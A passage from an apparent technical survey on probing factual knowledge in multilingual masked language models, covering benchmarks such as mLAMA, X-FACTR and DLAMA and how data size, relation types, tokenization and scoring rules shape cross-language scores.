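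Lucky guesses and habitual answers such as "Italy" can also produce low overlap, because they are usually right in one language and wrong in the rest. Some facts exist in five or fewer of the 23 languages, so a model cannot get them right in more than five. Low accuracy also limits overlap. Suppose a model gets 14 percent of a set of facts right in English and 2 percent in Russian. Even if every fact it gets right in Russian is also right in English, only one in seven of the facts it gets right in either language will be right in both.

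The overlap between English and Dutch is higher than one would expect by chance. If a model got 15 percent of the facts right in each of two languages, and the two sets were independent, about 2 percent of facts would be correct in both and 28 percent in at least one. The overlap would be 8 percent, but Jiang and colleagues found 34 percent. Shared knowledge is only one possible cause. Some facts are easy in both languages because the subject's name contains the answer or suggests a country.

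Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, measured the overlap for mBERT on mLAMA with the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of facts the model gets right in each of two languages. The index divides the number of facts correct in both by the number correct in at least one. Zhao and colleagues found the highest values among languages from the same part of the world, such as Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. They suggest that shared culture and vocabulary make it easier for languages to share facts. Indonesian and Malay also spell many names identically, so the model can often give exactly the same answer in both. All three languages also have fairly high scores, which raises the possible overlap.

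Another approach is to change only the subject's name. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English prompts from mLAMA, such as "Paris is the capital of ___", and replaced "Paris" with its name in another language. They then checked whether the model's predictions stayed the same, correct or not. Because the rest of the sentence is still English, a bad translation of the template cannot explain a change. The predictions agreed less when the name came from a language unlike English. For both XLM-R and the decoder model Llama 3, the script of the name made the most difference. Larger versions of XLM-R, with up to 10 billion parameters, were little more consistent than smaller ones. "Paris" and its Arabic name are evidently not interchangeable for these models, though the experiment does not measure how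 many facts they recall under either name.

### How much the amount of training text explains

The obvious explanation for the differences between languages is that mBERT was trained on more text in some of them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia dumps from October and November 2018, around the time of mBERT's release. They scored mBERT on mLAMA in all 53 languages, using the correct number of masks but not restricting which tokens could fill them. P@1 averaged 8.9 percent, ranging from 0.5 percent in Thai to 19.1 percent in English. They then correlated these scores with five measures of each Wikipedia's size.

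| Measure of size | Correlation with P@1 |
|---|---|
| Number of articles | 0.43 |
| Text of articles | 0.44 |
| Text of articles, compressed | 0.45 |
| Text of abstracts | 0.51 |
| Text of abstracts, compressed | 0.48 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, here between 18 and 26 percent. The correlation is slightly higher for abstracts, the summaries at the start of articles, than for full articles, as might be expected because T-REx takes its facts from abstracts. But the difference is too small to take seriously, because with only 53 languages the usual margin of error around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about 0.2 to 0.6.

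Languages with more text do seem to score higher, but the amount of text leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained. Even this modest relationship may depend a good deal on English, which has both the largest Wikipedia and the highest score. The scores are also raw, so some of the variation could come from testing languages on different sets of facts.

Kassner and colleagues plotted their own scores against the number of Wikipedia articles and saw no clear trend. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation of 0.43 can easily be hard to see on a graph, and they did not report a coefficient. They also used a different scoring rule and article counts from January 2021, more than two years after mBERT's training. Article counts can also mislead. The Cebuano Wikipedia consists mostly of machine-translated articles, which raise the count without necessarily adding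 much that a model could learn.

The size of a language's Wikipedia can be a poor guide to mBERT's score in that language. Italian and Japanese both have large Wikipedias, but mBERT scores 16.9 percent in Italian and 1.3 percent in Japanese. It scores 12.1 percent in Afrikaans, which has a small Wikipedia. Scores correlate much more strongly with answer length in tokens (−0.81), and on single-token answers mBERT does as well in Japanese as in Italian. Afrikaans may also benefit from its closeness to Dutch, though Zhao and colleagues did not isolate that effect.

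The total amount of text is probably too crude a measure, because a model needs text about the particular subjects in the test. With cross-lingual transfer, that text could be in another language. Oji and colleagues studied this in the decoder models that learned English first and Persian later. They removed all mentions of the test subjects from the Persian text, then asked the models to choose the right object from five similar ones. The models did little better than chance on subjects connected with Iran or the Persian-speaking world, which were far rarer in the English text than globally famous subjects. They did moderately well on the few that the English text mentions often. Oji and colleagues conclude that a strong presence in the English text is necessary for a fact to transfer but does not guarantee it.

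### Multilingual and monolingual models

Jiang and colleagues also compared mBERT with monolingual models on X-FACTR. The table gives accuracy in percent, again using the simplest method for filling several masks.

| Language | mBERT | Monolingual model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13.6 | 17.9 (BERT) |
| French | 10.2 | 10.4 (CamemBERT) |
| Russian | 1.9 | 6.8 (RuBERT) |
| Chinese | 2.5 | 5.5 (Chinese BERT) |
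| Turkish | 2.0 | 3.4 (BERTurk) |
| Greek | 4.5 | 3.0 (GreekBERT) |

mBERT also did better than the monolingual models in Dutch and Spanish, so neither type wins everywhere. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the training texts account for most of the differences. RuBERT read news as well as Wikipedia, for example, and BERTurk read web pages. That cannot be the whole story for Chinese, because Chinese BERT learned from the Chinese Wikipedia alone and still scored twice as high as mBERT. There, mBERT's limited capacity for each language is a more plausible cause. In Greek, the monolingual model had extra text and scored lower, which neither explanation predicts.

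XLM-R is newer than mBERT but generally scores lower on factual tests. On X-FACTR, its smaller version scored 8.2 percent in English and 4.7 percent in French, although it beat mBERT in Russian with 5.3 percent. Kassner and colleagues also got lower scores from XLM-R in early experiments, so they reported only mBERT's results. Zhao and colleagues found that the larger XLM-R averaged 6.9 percent on mLAMA, two points below mBERT, but beat mBERT in Japanese, Thai, Hindi and several other languages.

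mBERT scores higher than XLM-R here, which reverses their usual ranking, since XLM-R is better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Jiang and colleagues guess that XLM-R learned more abstract representations and so distinguishes less well between individual words and names. A simpler explanation is that mBERT trained only on Wikipedia, where the test facts come from, while XLM-R trained on general web pages.

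An experiment on the English LAMA gives some evidence about this. In *XLM-K*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2021; a different lead Jiang) continued training the smaller XLM-R. Training it to predict hidden words in Wikipedia text raised its T-REx score only from 21.7 to 22.8 percent. A version that also learned to match names with descriptions in other languages, and to pick out the object of a Wikidata triple, reached 29.7 percent. A little more Wikipedia text therefore did not close the gap with mBERT-style scores, though it is a poor substitute for training on Wikipedia from the start. The original 21.7 percent is also no better than the fixed-answers baseline.

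### Newer models

Researchers have since released stronger multilingual masked models. *EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) presents models of up to 2.1 billion parameters trained on 15 languages. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) presents models that cover more than 1,800 languages and outperform XLM-R in classification and in finding relevant documents. Both papers report standard benchmarks for such tasks, but neither reports a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, so the language-by-language evidence on masked models still comes from mBERT and XLM-R. As XLM-R's record shows, better results on other tasks do not reliably predict how the newer models would score on factual tests.

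Research on factual knowledge has largely moved to decoder models. Many translated templates have the object in the middle of the sentence, so a decoder model would have to predict it without the words that follow. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) introduces KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages with prompts that always end with the object. Its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones because the models, facts and wording have all changed.

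## Scores by relation type and by choice of facts

BERT's larger version averages 32 percent on T-REx, the main part of LAMA, but its scores vary widely by relation. It gets about three quarters of the facts about capitals right, and about a quarter of those in relations where a subject can have several objects. Scores also depend on which facts the researchers chose for each relation, and both mLAMA and X-FACTR took their facts from English sources.

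### One-to-one, many-to-one and many-to-many relations

In a one-to-one relation, each subject has one object and each object belongs to one subject. Paris is the capital of France and of no other country. In a many-to-one relation, many subjects share an object. A person has only one birthplace, but many people were born in Paris. In a many-to-many relation, a subject can also have several objects. Kenya has diplomatic relations with many countries, and each of those countries has diplomatic relations with many others.

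Petroni and colleagues give separate T-REx results for the three classes. The table shows P@1 in percent and again includes the fixed-answers and extraction baselines.

| Class | Relations | Facts | Fixed answers | Extraction | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |

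BERT's score on one-to-one relations is impressive because fixed answers are almost never right there. On many-to-many relations, the larger BERT beats fixed answers by only about two points and does no better than the smaller BERT. The extraction system scores highest on these relations, so the facts are not simply harder to find in text.

The one-to-one class contains only "capital" and "capital of". Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, count 703 and 234 LAMA facts for these relations, which gives the 937 in the table. Many of the subjects are provinces or counties rather than countries, and some of their names contain the answer, as in "Province of Genoa". These two relations, out of 41, account for 11 percent of the larger BERT's total in the average over relations. Without them, its average would be 30.1 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for fixed answers, and its lead would shrink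 from ten points to seven.

### How the possible answers affect a score

For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the test records Uganda as the answer. The larger BERT ranks India first, which is also true. Suppose a test has five such facts about Kenya, each with a different country as the answer. The prompt is the same for all five, so the model gives the same top answer each time, and even a model that knew all five countries would score only 20 percent on them.

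To avoid this, Petroni and colleagues remove the other valid objects from the candidates before ranking them. However, a true answer missing from the data still counts as wrong. Jiang and colleagues score X-FACTR more leniently by accepting any listed object, so a model that can name only one of Kenya's partners scores as well as one that can name them all.

Guessing is easier when there are fewer possible answers. *Language Representation Projection* (2023) reports an average of about 90 candidates per relation for typed querying of mBERT on mLAMA, so a random guess would be right about 1 percent of the time. One set of facts about continents in DLAMA has only five candidates, so a random guess would be right at least 20 percent of the time, and more often for Egypt, where both Africa and Asia count as correct.

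One answer can also dominate a relation, as French does among native languages. In mLAMA, Keleg and Magdy found that Islam is the answer to 54 percent of the English facts about religion. mBERT scored 54.6 percent on religion in Russian, about what it would get by always answering "Islam" if the Russian facts have a similar mix. It scored 30.1 percent in Korean, 23.1 percent in Arabic and only 1.5 percent in English. The English template, "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", favours words such as "Muslim" and "Christian", while nearly all the recorded answers are nouns such as "Islam". The low English score is therefore mostly a problem with word forms. (Another set of facts, WIKI-UNI, avoids dominant answers by making every answer in a relation equally common.)

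For DLAMA, their own test with separate facts about different parts of the world, Keleg and Magdy measured the variety of answers in each relation by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

Here p(o) is the share of facts with object o. H is 0 if every fact has the same answer, as when the facts give Arabic as the official language of each of the 22 Arab League countries. H is 1 if there are two equally common answers, and about 4.5 for the capitals of those countries, which are all different.

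Entropy also gives a minimum score for the fixed-answers baseline. H is the average of −log₂ p(o) over the facts, so it cannot be smaller than the value for the most common answer. That answer's share must therefore be at least 2^(−H). The next table applies this to some of DLAMA's results for the smaller English BERT. The minimums are approximate because the published entropies have only one decimal place.

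| Relation and region | Entropy | Fixed answer, at least | BERT's P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language of a work, Western | 0.4 | 76% | 88.9% |
| Country of origin, Asian | 0.5 | 71% | 79.7% |
| Native language, Arab | 1.0 | 50% | 67.7% |
| Instrument, Arab | 0.9 | 54% | 1.9% |
| Capital, Western | 4.2 | 5% | 84.2% |

BERT scores about the same on capitals and original languages, but giving the same answer to every question would make only the capitals score hard to match. When one answer is correct for many of the facts in a relation, a model doesn't benefit if it rarely gives that answer, as the instrument row shows.

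### Relations in different languages

Kassner et al. and Jiang et al. publish only each language's average over relations. DLAMA reports scores for individual relations, though for monolingual models: English BERT, the Arabic arBERT, the Korean KyKim and the Spanish BETO. The table shows their P@1, in percent, with typed querying on facts about Western countries. The sets of facts in the four columns overlap but are not identical.

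| Relation | English | Arabic | Korean | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of | 76.9 | 84.6 | 26.9 | 73.1 |
| Native language | 74.4 | 72.8 | 2.3 | 78.6 |
| Country where a place is | 45.6 | 47.4 | 42.1 | 47.7 |
| Place of birth | 8.8 | 22.3 | 55.8 | 0.9 |
| Country of origin | 5.5 | 8.7 | 19.2 | 60.0 |
| Instrument | 27.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| Record label | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sister city | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

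Some relations rank similarly across languages. All four models do badly on sister cities and record labels, and they all score between 42 and 48 percent on the country where a place is located. Other relations rank very differently from one language to another. For example, place of birth has the highest Korean score in the table but the second-lowest Spanish score.

DLAMA's scoring rule helps explain the Korean result for birthplaces. It accepts any territory that contains the birthplace, so "United States of America" is correct for someone born in New York City. The Korean model often predicts a country, such as Japan or the United States, and the right country is easier to predict than the right city.

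Because these models were trained on different texts, the table cannot isolate the effect of language. Kassner and colleagues come closer by counting the most frequent answers of one model, mBERT, on the same facts in English, German, Dutch and Italian. For record labels, mBERT answered EMI most often in all four languages, between 202 and 267 times in each. For instruments, its most frequent answer was the guitar in English and German, the piano in Dutch and the harp in Italian.

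An answer that stays the same across languages doesn't necessarily reflect a stored fact. FIFA was mBERT's most common answer about membership in all four languages, but the subjects include the football associations of Vanuatu and San Marino. FIFA is an obvious guess in any of these languages once the prompt mentions a football association.

### Facts from English Wikipedia

LAMA and X-FACTR both draw facts from T-REx, a collection of Wikidata facts that a program matched to article summaries in the English Wikipedia. Keleg and Magdy suspected that this selection favours Western subjects. For 26 relations involving people or places, they found that 64 percent of the facts in LAMA and 63 percent of those in X-FACTR were connected with 21 Western countries.

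The share of Western facts varies greatly by relation. In LAMA, 371 of the 383 facts about employers are Western, but only 15 percent of those about religion are. In X-FACTR, 48 percent of the facts about religion are Western. Two tests that use the same relation can therefore differ a good deal in what they measure.

For DLAMA, Keleg and Magdy collected up to 1,000 facts per relation for each region from Wikidata. They paired Western facts with facts about Arab countries, 13 countries in East and Southeast Asia, and 12 in South America. DLAMA has 78,259 facts in 20 relations. They preferred facts whose subjects have long Wikipedia articles in any of several relevant languages. They kept only facts with names in both English and the other language of the pair (Arabic, Korean or Spanish), so both languages have the same facts. This makes the scores easier to compare than mLAMA's, but it leaves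 out people and places that have no English name in Wikidata.

arBERT trails English BERT by much less on DLAMA's Arab and Western facts than on mLAMA's facts. On mLAMA, arBERT scores 24.4 percent and English BERT 37.9 percent, a gap of 13.5 points. On DLAMA, they score 27.7 and 29.6 percent, a gap of 1.9 points. The gap narrows partly because DLAMA accepts broader answers, such as a country for a birthplace. Without those answers, the scores are 22.6 and 27.5 percent, a gap of 4.9 points. Most of the change is in English BERT's score, which suggests that mLAMA's facts favoured it.

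### Facts about a language's own region

The table compares mBERT with the monolingual models on DLAMA, in percent. "Local" means facts about the non-Western region in each pair. One might expect a model to do best on Arab facts in Arabic and on Asian facts in Korean.

| Prompts | Local region | mBERT, local | mBERT, Western | Monolingual, local | Monolingual, Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arab | 13.7 | 15.1 | 33.6 | 23.0 |
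| English | Arab | 21.2 | 37.7 | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| Korean | Asian | 16.4 | 28.5 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| English | Asian | 33.0 | 39.9 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| Spanish | South American | 25.4 | 33.8 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| English | South American | 27.0 | 37.6 | 26.9 | 31.3 |

mBERT does better on Western facts whatever the language of the prompt. It also gets more Arab facts right in English than in Arabic, and twice as many Asian facts right in English as in Korean. The Arabic and Korean monolingual models do better on the local facts. The Spanish model does not, but Spain counts as Western here, so its language belongs to both regions.

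English BERT scores higher on Asian facts than on Western ones, mostly because of one relation, country of origin. It predicts "Japan" so often for this relation that it scores 79.7 percent on Asian works and 4.3 percent on Western ones. Without this relation, it would score about 35 percent on Asian facts and 34 percent on Western facts.

*GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tests models on customs and everyday practices for which the right answer depends on the country. For example, the answer to "In traditional Chinese weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually ___" is red, but for American weddings it is white. People from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya helped write the 3,125 prompts, which are in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. The model chooses from a list of about five answers, and guessing at random would be right about a quarter of the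 time.

To keep common words from winning by default, Yin and colleagues subtract a second score from each answer's score:

s = l − l′

Here l is the average log probability of the answer's tokens in the full prompt, and l′ is the same average with the country removed from the prompt. The score depends on how much mentioning China raises or lowers the probability of "white", so "white" gains nothing from being likely for weddings in general.

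The researchers tested eleven multilingual models: four masked models, including mBERT and both sizes of XLM-R, four decoder models, and three models that read the whole prompt before generating an answer. Most scores were between 30 and 40 percent. mBERT's scores are below, with those for each language's own country in bold.

| Prompts | United States | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
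| English | **31** | 30 | 41 | 21 | 31 |
| Chinese | 35 | **31** | 39 | 32 | 41 |
| Hindi | 42 | 29 | **35** | 34 | 29 |
| Persian | 49 | 28 | 39 | **48** | 39 |
| Swahili | 28 | 34 | 28 | 21 | **27** |

mBERT averages 34.2 percent on the bold scores and 33.4 percent on the others, so it has practically no advantage on a language's own country. The larger XLM-R has no advantage either, averaging 34.3 and 34.5 percent.

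Persian was the best language for questions about the United States in all eleven models. Yin and colleagues suggest that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, so American customs may be described less often in English than one would expect. Their evidence is thin because it consists of word counts for one topic, staple foods, and some of the Chinese counts are as low as three. Each score in the table is also based on 25 questions in five wordings, so one question can change it by several points. The agreement of eleven models adds little, since a Persian translation that hinted at the answer would have affected them all.

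*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions instead of fill-in-the-blank tests. It tested eight instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to follow requests. Nearly all were decoder models, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The 49,280 questions, each with one right and three wrong answers, cover nine countries and are written in seven languages. They are about the locations of monuments and national parks, the years in which wars began, and the birth years of leaders.

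The next table gives the accuracy of two of the models in percent. The Western languages are English, German, Spanish and Russian, and the others are Hindi, Japanese and Chinese.

| Topic | GPT-4, Western languages | GPT-4, others | Mixtral, Western languages | Mixtral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 92.1 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 31.6 |
| National parks | 94.0 | 72.6 | 82.9 | 25.3 |
| Wars | 70.1 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 40.9 |
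| Leaders | 60.9 | 47.9 | 84.9 | 23.4 |

The ranking of topics by score changes with the language here too. Wars are Mixtral's worst topic in the Western languages and its best in the others. A topic's difficulty also depends on the wrong options. For wars and leaders, these are years within a decade of the correct year, while for monuments and parks they are other regions of the same country.

Tanwar and colleagues found that a country's main language was often not the best one for questions about it, and that English often worked better. Yet models sometimes answered more questions correctly about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain. A model's knowledge of a country is evidently separate from its ability to answer in that country's language. The smallest version of LLaMA-2, one of the weaker models, scored 3.8 percent on Hindi questions about monuments, far below the 25 percent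 expected from random choice. It probably failed to give answers in the required form, so the score does not measure how many of the monuments' locations it had stored.

### What an average over relations hides

Unlike LAMA, DLAMA averages its overall scores over facts. Averaging over relations instead changes the size of the regional differences. The figures are again P@1 in percent.

| Model | Averaged over | Arab facts | Western facts | Difference |
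|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | Facts | 27.5 | 31.3 | 3.8 in favour of Western |
| English BERT | Relations | 35.0 | 45.5 | 10.5 in favour of Western |
| arBERT | Facts | 33.6 | 23.0 | 10.6 in favour of Arab |
| arBERT | Relations | 36.9 | 32.0 | 4.9 in favour of Arab |

English BERT's preference for Western facts looks nearly three times as large when every relation counts equally, while arBERT's preference for Arab facts looks half as large. Relations with few facts cause much of this change. For example, English BERT gets 36 percent of the Arab capitals right and 84 percent of the Western ones, but the test includes only 22 Arab capitals and 19 Western ones.

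Neither average shows whether a model did well by naming many different capitals or by repeating one answer that happened to be common. To find out, one would need to compare each relation's score in each language with the score a fixed answer would get on the same facts. mLAMA and X-FACTR contain the facts needed for this comparison, but their published results give only the averages.

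## How tokens and scoring rules change the scores

In English, mBERT scores 13.6 percent on X-FACTR and 35.0 percent on mLAMA, although both tests take most of their facts from T-REx. The two tests use different rules to turn the model's probabilities into an answer. LAMA hardly needed such a rule because it kept only facts with single-token answers, but the same restriction would leave few facts in many languages. The rules for longer answers affect some languages much more than others, so they also change the gap between two languages' scores.

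### Why longer answers are hard for a masked model

In X-FACTR, 59 percent of the English answers and 94 percent of the Greek ones have more than one token. Tokenizers split even well-known names. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) found that one version of English BERT splits 32 percent of the names of 194 UN member countries, including "Togo" ("To" and "##go"). RoBERTa, another English masked language model, splits 88 percent. For the smaller XLM-R, a test limited to one-token answers would lose 32 percent of the facts in an average LAMA relation and 74 percent of the facts about continents.

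To allow answers longer than one token, the researcher first has to choose the number of masks. With one mask, a model can't answer "United States", and with three it has to add an extra token because it can't leave a mask empty.

The tokens also have to fit together. When a prompt has two masks, the model gives separate probabilities for each position. Suppose it considers three cities possible: Los Angeles (40 percent), New York (35 percent) and New Orleans (15 percent). "New" is then the most likely first token, at 50 percent, and "Angeles" is the most likely second token, at 40 percent. Taking the best token at each position gives "New Angeles". The probability of a whole name is

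p(w₁, w₂) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁)

where the last term is the probability of the second token once the first is in place. To get it, one has to fill in "New" and run the model again, which raises "York" to 70 percent.

### How X-FACTR and mLAMA choose an answer

X-FACTR lets the model produce any tokens. A program inserts one mask, then two, and so on up to a maximum of five in English, French, Dutch and Spanish and ten in the other languages. It fills in each version of the prompt separately. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, which they illustrate with three masks in "Barack Obama is a ___ by profession":

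| Method | Order of prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | All tokens at once | United of president |
| Left to right | First, second, third | United State President |
| Most confident first | "cabinet", then "minister", then "of" | minister of cabinet |

The program can then refine the result by masking one token at a time and predicting it again until the tokens stop changing. Finally, it adds the log probabilities of the tokens in each version and picks the version with the highest sum.

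mLAMA uses typed querying, with a fixed list of objects. For an object e with l tokens, Kassner and colleagues insert l masks and look up the probability of each of its tokens at the corresponding mask. The score is the average log probability:

score(e) = (1/l) Σ log p(mask i = eᵢ)

The object with the highest score is the model's answer. Each name on the list has fixed tokens, so the program doesn't have to search for tokens that fit together.

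The two rules can give different answers from the same probabilities. In this example, which uses an invented prompt and invented numbers, the prompt is "The head office of Banco Azul is in ___" and the correct answer is Buenos Aires. The example allows at most two masks.

| Answer | On the list? | Log probability of each token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | Yes | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
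| Buenos Aires | Yes | −1.7, −1.9 | −3.6 | −1.8 |
| the city | No | −0.9, −0.7 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

Suppose "Madrid" is the most likely answer with one mask, and "the" and "city" are the most likely tokens with two. With parallel prediction, X-FACTR's rule picks "the city" because its score of −1.6 is higher than the −2.0 for "Madrid". mLAMA's rule picks "Buenos Aires", which scores −1.8, because "the city" is not on its list of candidate answers. With the same list, mLAMA would pick "Madrid" if it added the log probabilities instead of averaging them.

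### Adding or averaging

Whether it is better to add or average token scores depends on which other tokens are visible when the model predicts each one. "Aires" is hard to predict when the whole name is masked but almost certain when "Buenos" is visible.

| Visible parts of the name | "Buenos" | "Aires" | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.7 | −1.9 | −3.6 | −1.8 |
| Earlier tokens | −1.7 | −0.1 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
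| All other tokens | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The formula for a whole name gives the correct log probability, −1.8, which is the sum in the second row. When the whole name is hidden, as in mLAMA, the sum is too low because it counts the same uncertainty twice. In this example, averaging happens to correct the error. When the model can see the earlier tokens, the sum is correct and the average is too high.

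The third row corresponds to the pseudo-log-likelihood, a common way of scoring sentences with a masked model, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) studied for speech recognition and translation. This method masks each token in turn, leaves the rest visible and adds up the log probabilities. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed with English BERT that it greatly inflates the scores of words of several tokens. "Souvenir", for example, is split into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", and each piece is easy to guess from the other two. Also hiding the later pieces of the word when scoring each piece, as in the second row, gave scores that agreed better with word frequency and with the decoder model GPT-2. Hiding the whole word seemed to penalise long words too heavily.

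Wiland and colleagues used Kauf and Ivanova's method to rank complete sentences, one for each possible answer. Adding the tokens' log probabilities gave better results than averaging them. mLAMA hides all the tokens of an answer at once, so this result does not show that mLAMA should have added them too.

Wiland and colleagues also found that scores fell significantly when they counted only the answer's tokens instead of the whole sentence. One likely reason is that a correct answer makes the other words easier to predict. For example, "Kampala" at the end of a sentence about capitals should make "Uganda" more likely at the beginning.

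### How much the decoding method matters

Jiang and colleagues compared these methods for mBERT on X-FACTR. The table shows accuracy in percent. The methods in the last three rows refine the first prediction.

| Method | English | English, one token | English, longer | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Left to right | 13.5 | 20.4 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Most confident first | 13.6 | 19.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
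| Most confident first, refined | 13.7 | 19.4 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Same, with averaging | 8.6 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Same, with updated probabilities | 12.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |

The first three methods give nearly the same overall score in English, but the Chinese score more than doubles depending on the method. On the same facts, mBERT seems to do five times as well in English as in Chinese with parallel prediction, but only twice as well when it first fills in the token it is most confident about.

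Averaging, or length normalisation, was meant to stop the sum from favouring short answers, but it halved the score on one-token answers in English. Most tokens in this method have visible neighbours, so the average overrates long answers, and without a list of candidate answers any fluent phrase can rank first. Updating the probabilities after each change has a similar effect, because all the other tokens then help predict each one. It raised the score on longer answers but lowered it on one-token answers. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ___", parallel prediction gives "Spanish", while the method that does best on longer English answers gives "his own words".

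Many of the errors come from choosing the wrong number of masks. When Jiang and colleagues gave mBERT the correct number, its accuracy rose by an average of 75 percent across languages. This increase is relative, like a rise from 4 percent to 7, and accuracy stayed below 20 percent.

The number of masks also affects the scores of diffusion language models, newer masked models that write text by filling in masks over several rounds. In *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly*, Liu, Yang and Su (2026) asked such models to fill in a missing line of a computer program. One model, LLaDA, succeeded in 44.5 percent of cases on average across four fixed numbers of masks, and in 87.6 percent with the correct number. The missing lines averaged nine or ten tokens, so the gain might well be smaller for names.

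Liu and colleagues found a way to estimate the number of masks needed without knowing the answer. The model's average confidence falls as masks are added, but it peaks slightly near the correct number. Dividing the confidence by its usual value for that many masks makes the peak easier to find. With this method, LLaDA's average rose from 44.8 to 65.5 percent on a slightly smaller set of cases. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) instead uses a small additional network to predict the length from the model's internal vectors. The order of prediction also matters. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that different decoding procedures can give the same complete answer different probabilities.

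### Answer length in Japanese and Italian

Zhao and colleagues avoided the choice by always giving the model the correct number of masks. Even so, mBERT did far better on mLAMA in Italian than in Japanese, except on answers of one token:

| | Italian | Japanese | Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers (P@1, percent) | 16.94 | 1.34 | 12.05 |
| One-token answers (P@1, percent) | 15.27 | 15.34 | 17.00 |
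| Number of one-token answers | 1,675 | 126 | 498 |

The correlation between P@1 and answer length is −0.81, so in a linear fit answer length would account for about two thirds of the variation in P@1 between languages, compared with about a quarter at most for the amount of Wikipedia text. For XLM-R, the correlation was −0.74. XLM-R's vocabulary includes 244 of the Japanese answers as single tokens, and its overall Japanese score is higher, at 4.78 percent.

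Answer length will always have some effect on scores, because every token in an answer has to be right. If a model predicted each token correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get 60 percent of one-token answers right but only 22 percent of three-token answers.

This is good evidence that the overall scores exaggerate the difference between Italian and Japanese, but it doesn't show that mBERT recalls as many facts in Japanese as in Italian. Japanese has only 126 one-token answers, so the margin of error is about six points. Those answers also cover a different set of facts from the 1,675 in Italian. Names that have their own token tend to be frequent in the training text, so the Japanese ones may be mostly famous places.

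Part of the correlation may reflect what the model knows, because a rare name usually has more tokens and the model has had less text from which to learn about it. In Italian, mBERT does slightly better on all answers taken together than on one-token answers, so length isn't always a handicap. Long answers may be a problem mainly in languages where mBERT's vocabulary breaks names into many small pieces.

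### Which answers count as correct

A model can also lose points by giving a correct answer in an unexpected form. X-FACTR accepts aliases such as "America" and "the US" and ignores capitalization, but Jiang and colleagues found that its scoring rule still rejected some correct answers, including "the Federal Republic of Germany" for Germany. These made up about 3 percent of a sample of predictions in English, Spanish and Greek. The rule accepted only 12 percent of the Greek predictions in the sample, so counting the correct answers it rejected would have raised the Greek score by a quarter.

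Zhao and colleagues tried a looser rule, the partial match, which ignores extra tokens before or after the answer. It accepts "Delhi, India" for Delhi and "the galaxy" for galaxy. These are some of mBERT's scores on mLAMA, in percent:

| Language | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19.1 | 22.6 |
| French | 12.7 | 20.2 |
| Chinese | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Russian | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Japanese | 1.3 | 4.9 |
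| Average of 53 languages | 8.9 | 11.8 |

Russian and Japanese scores more than triple, while the English score rises by less than a fifth. Requiring an exact match therefore seems to penalise some languages more than others, although part of the increase comes from the extra attempts allowed under the partial match. Zhao and colleagues tried every number of masks up to the length of the longest answer in the relation and accepted the fact if any attempt succeeded, so the model had more chances on relations with long answers. A partial match would also accept "Equatorial Guinea" when the correct answer is Guinea.

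Scorers also have to decide whether to accept an answer in the wrong language. Jiang and colleagues studied this with code-switching, mixing two languages in one text. They took Wikipedia sentences that mention people, places and things from X-FACTR, and in 30 percent of the sentences they replaced these names with their equivalents in another language. For example, "Obama" might appear in English spelling in a Greek sentence, or in Greek spelling in an English one. They continued training mBERT on these sentences to predict hidden words, and trained another copy on the original sentences for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent, first when only answers in the language of the prompt count and then when English answers count too.

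| Prompts | Training | Prompt language only | Either language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | None added | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| French | Original sentences | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| French | Mixed sentences | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Russian | None added | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Russian | Original sentences | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Russian | Mixed sentences | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Greek | None added | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Greek | Original sentences | 11.5 | 12.7 |
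| Greek | Mixed sentences | 9.3 | 18.4 |

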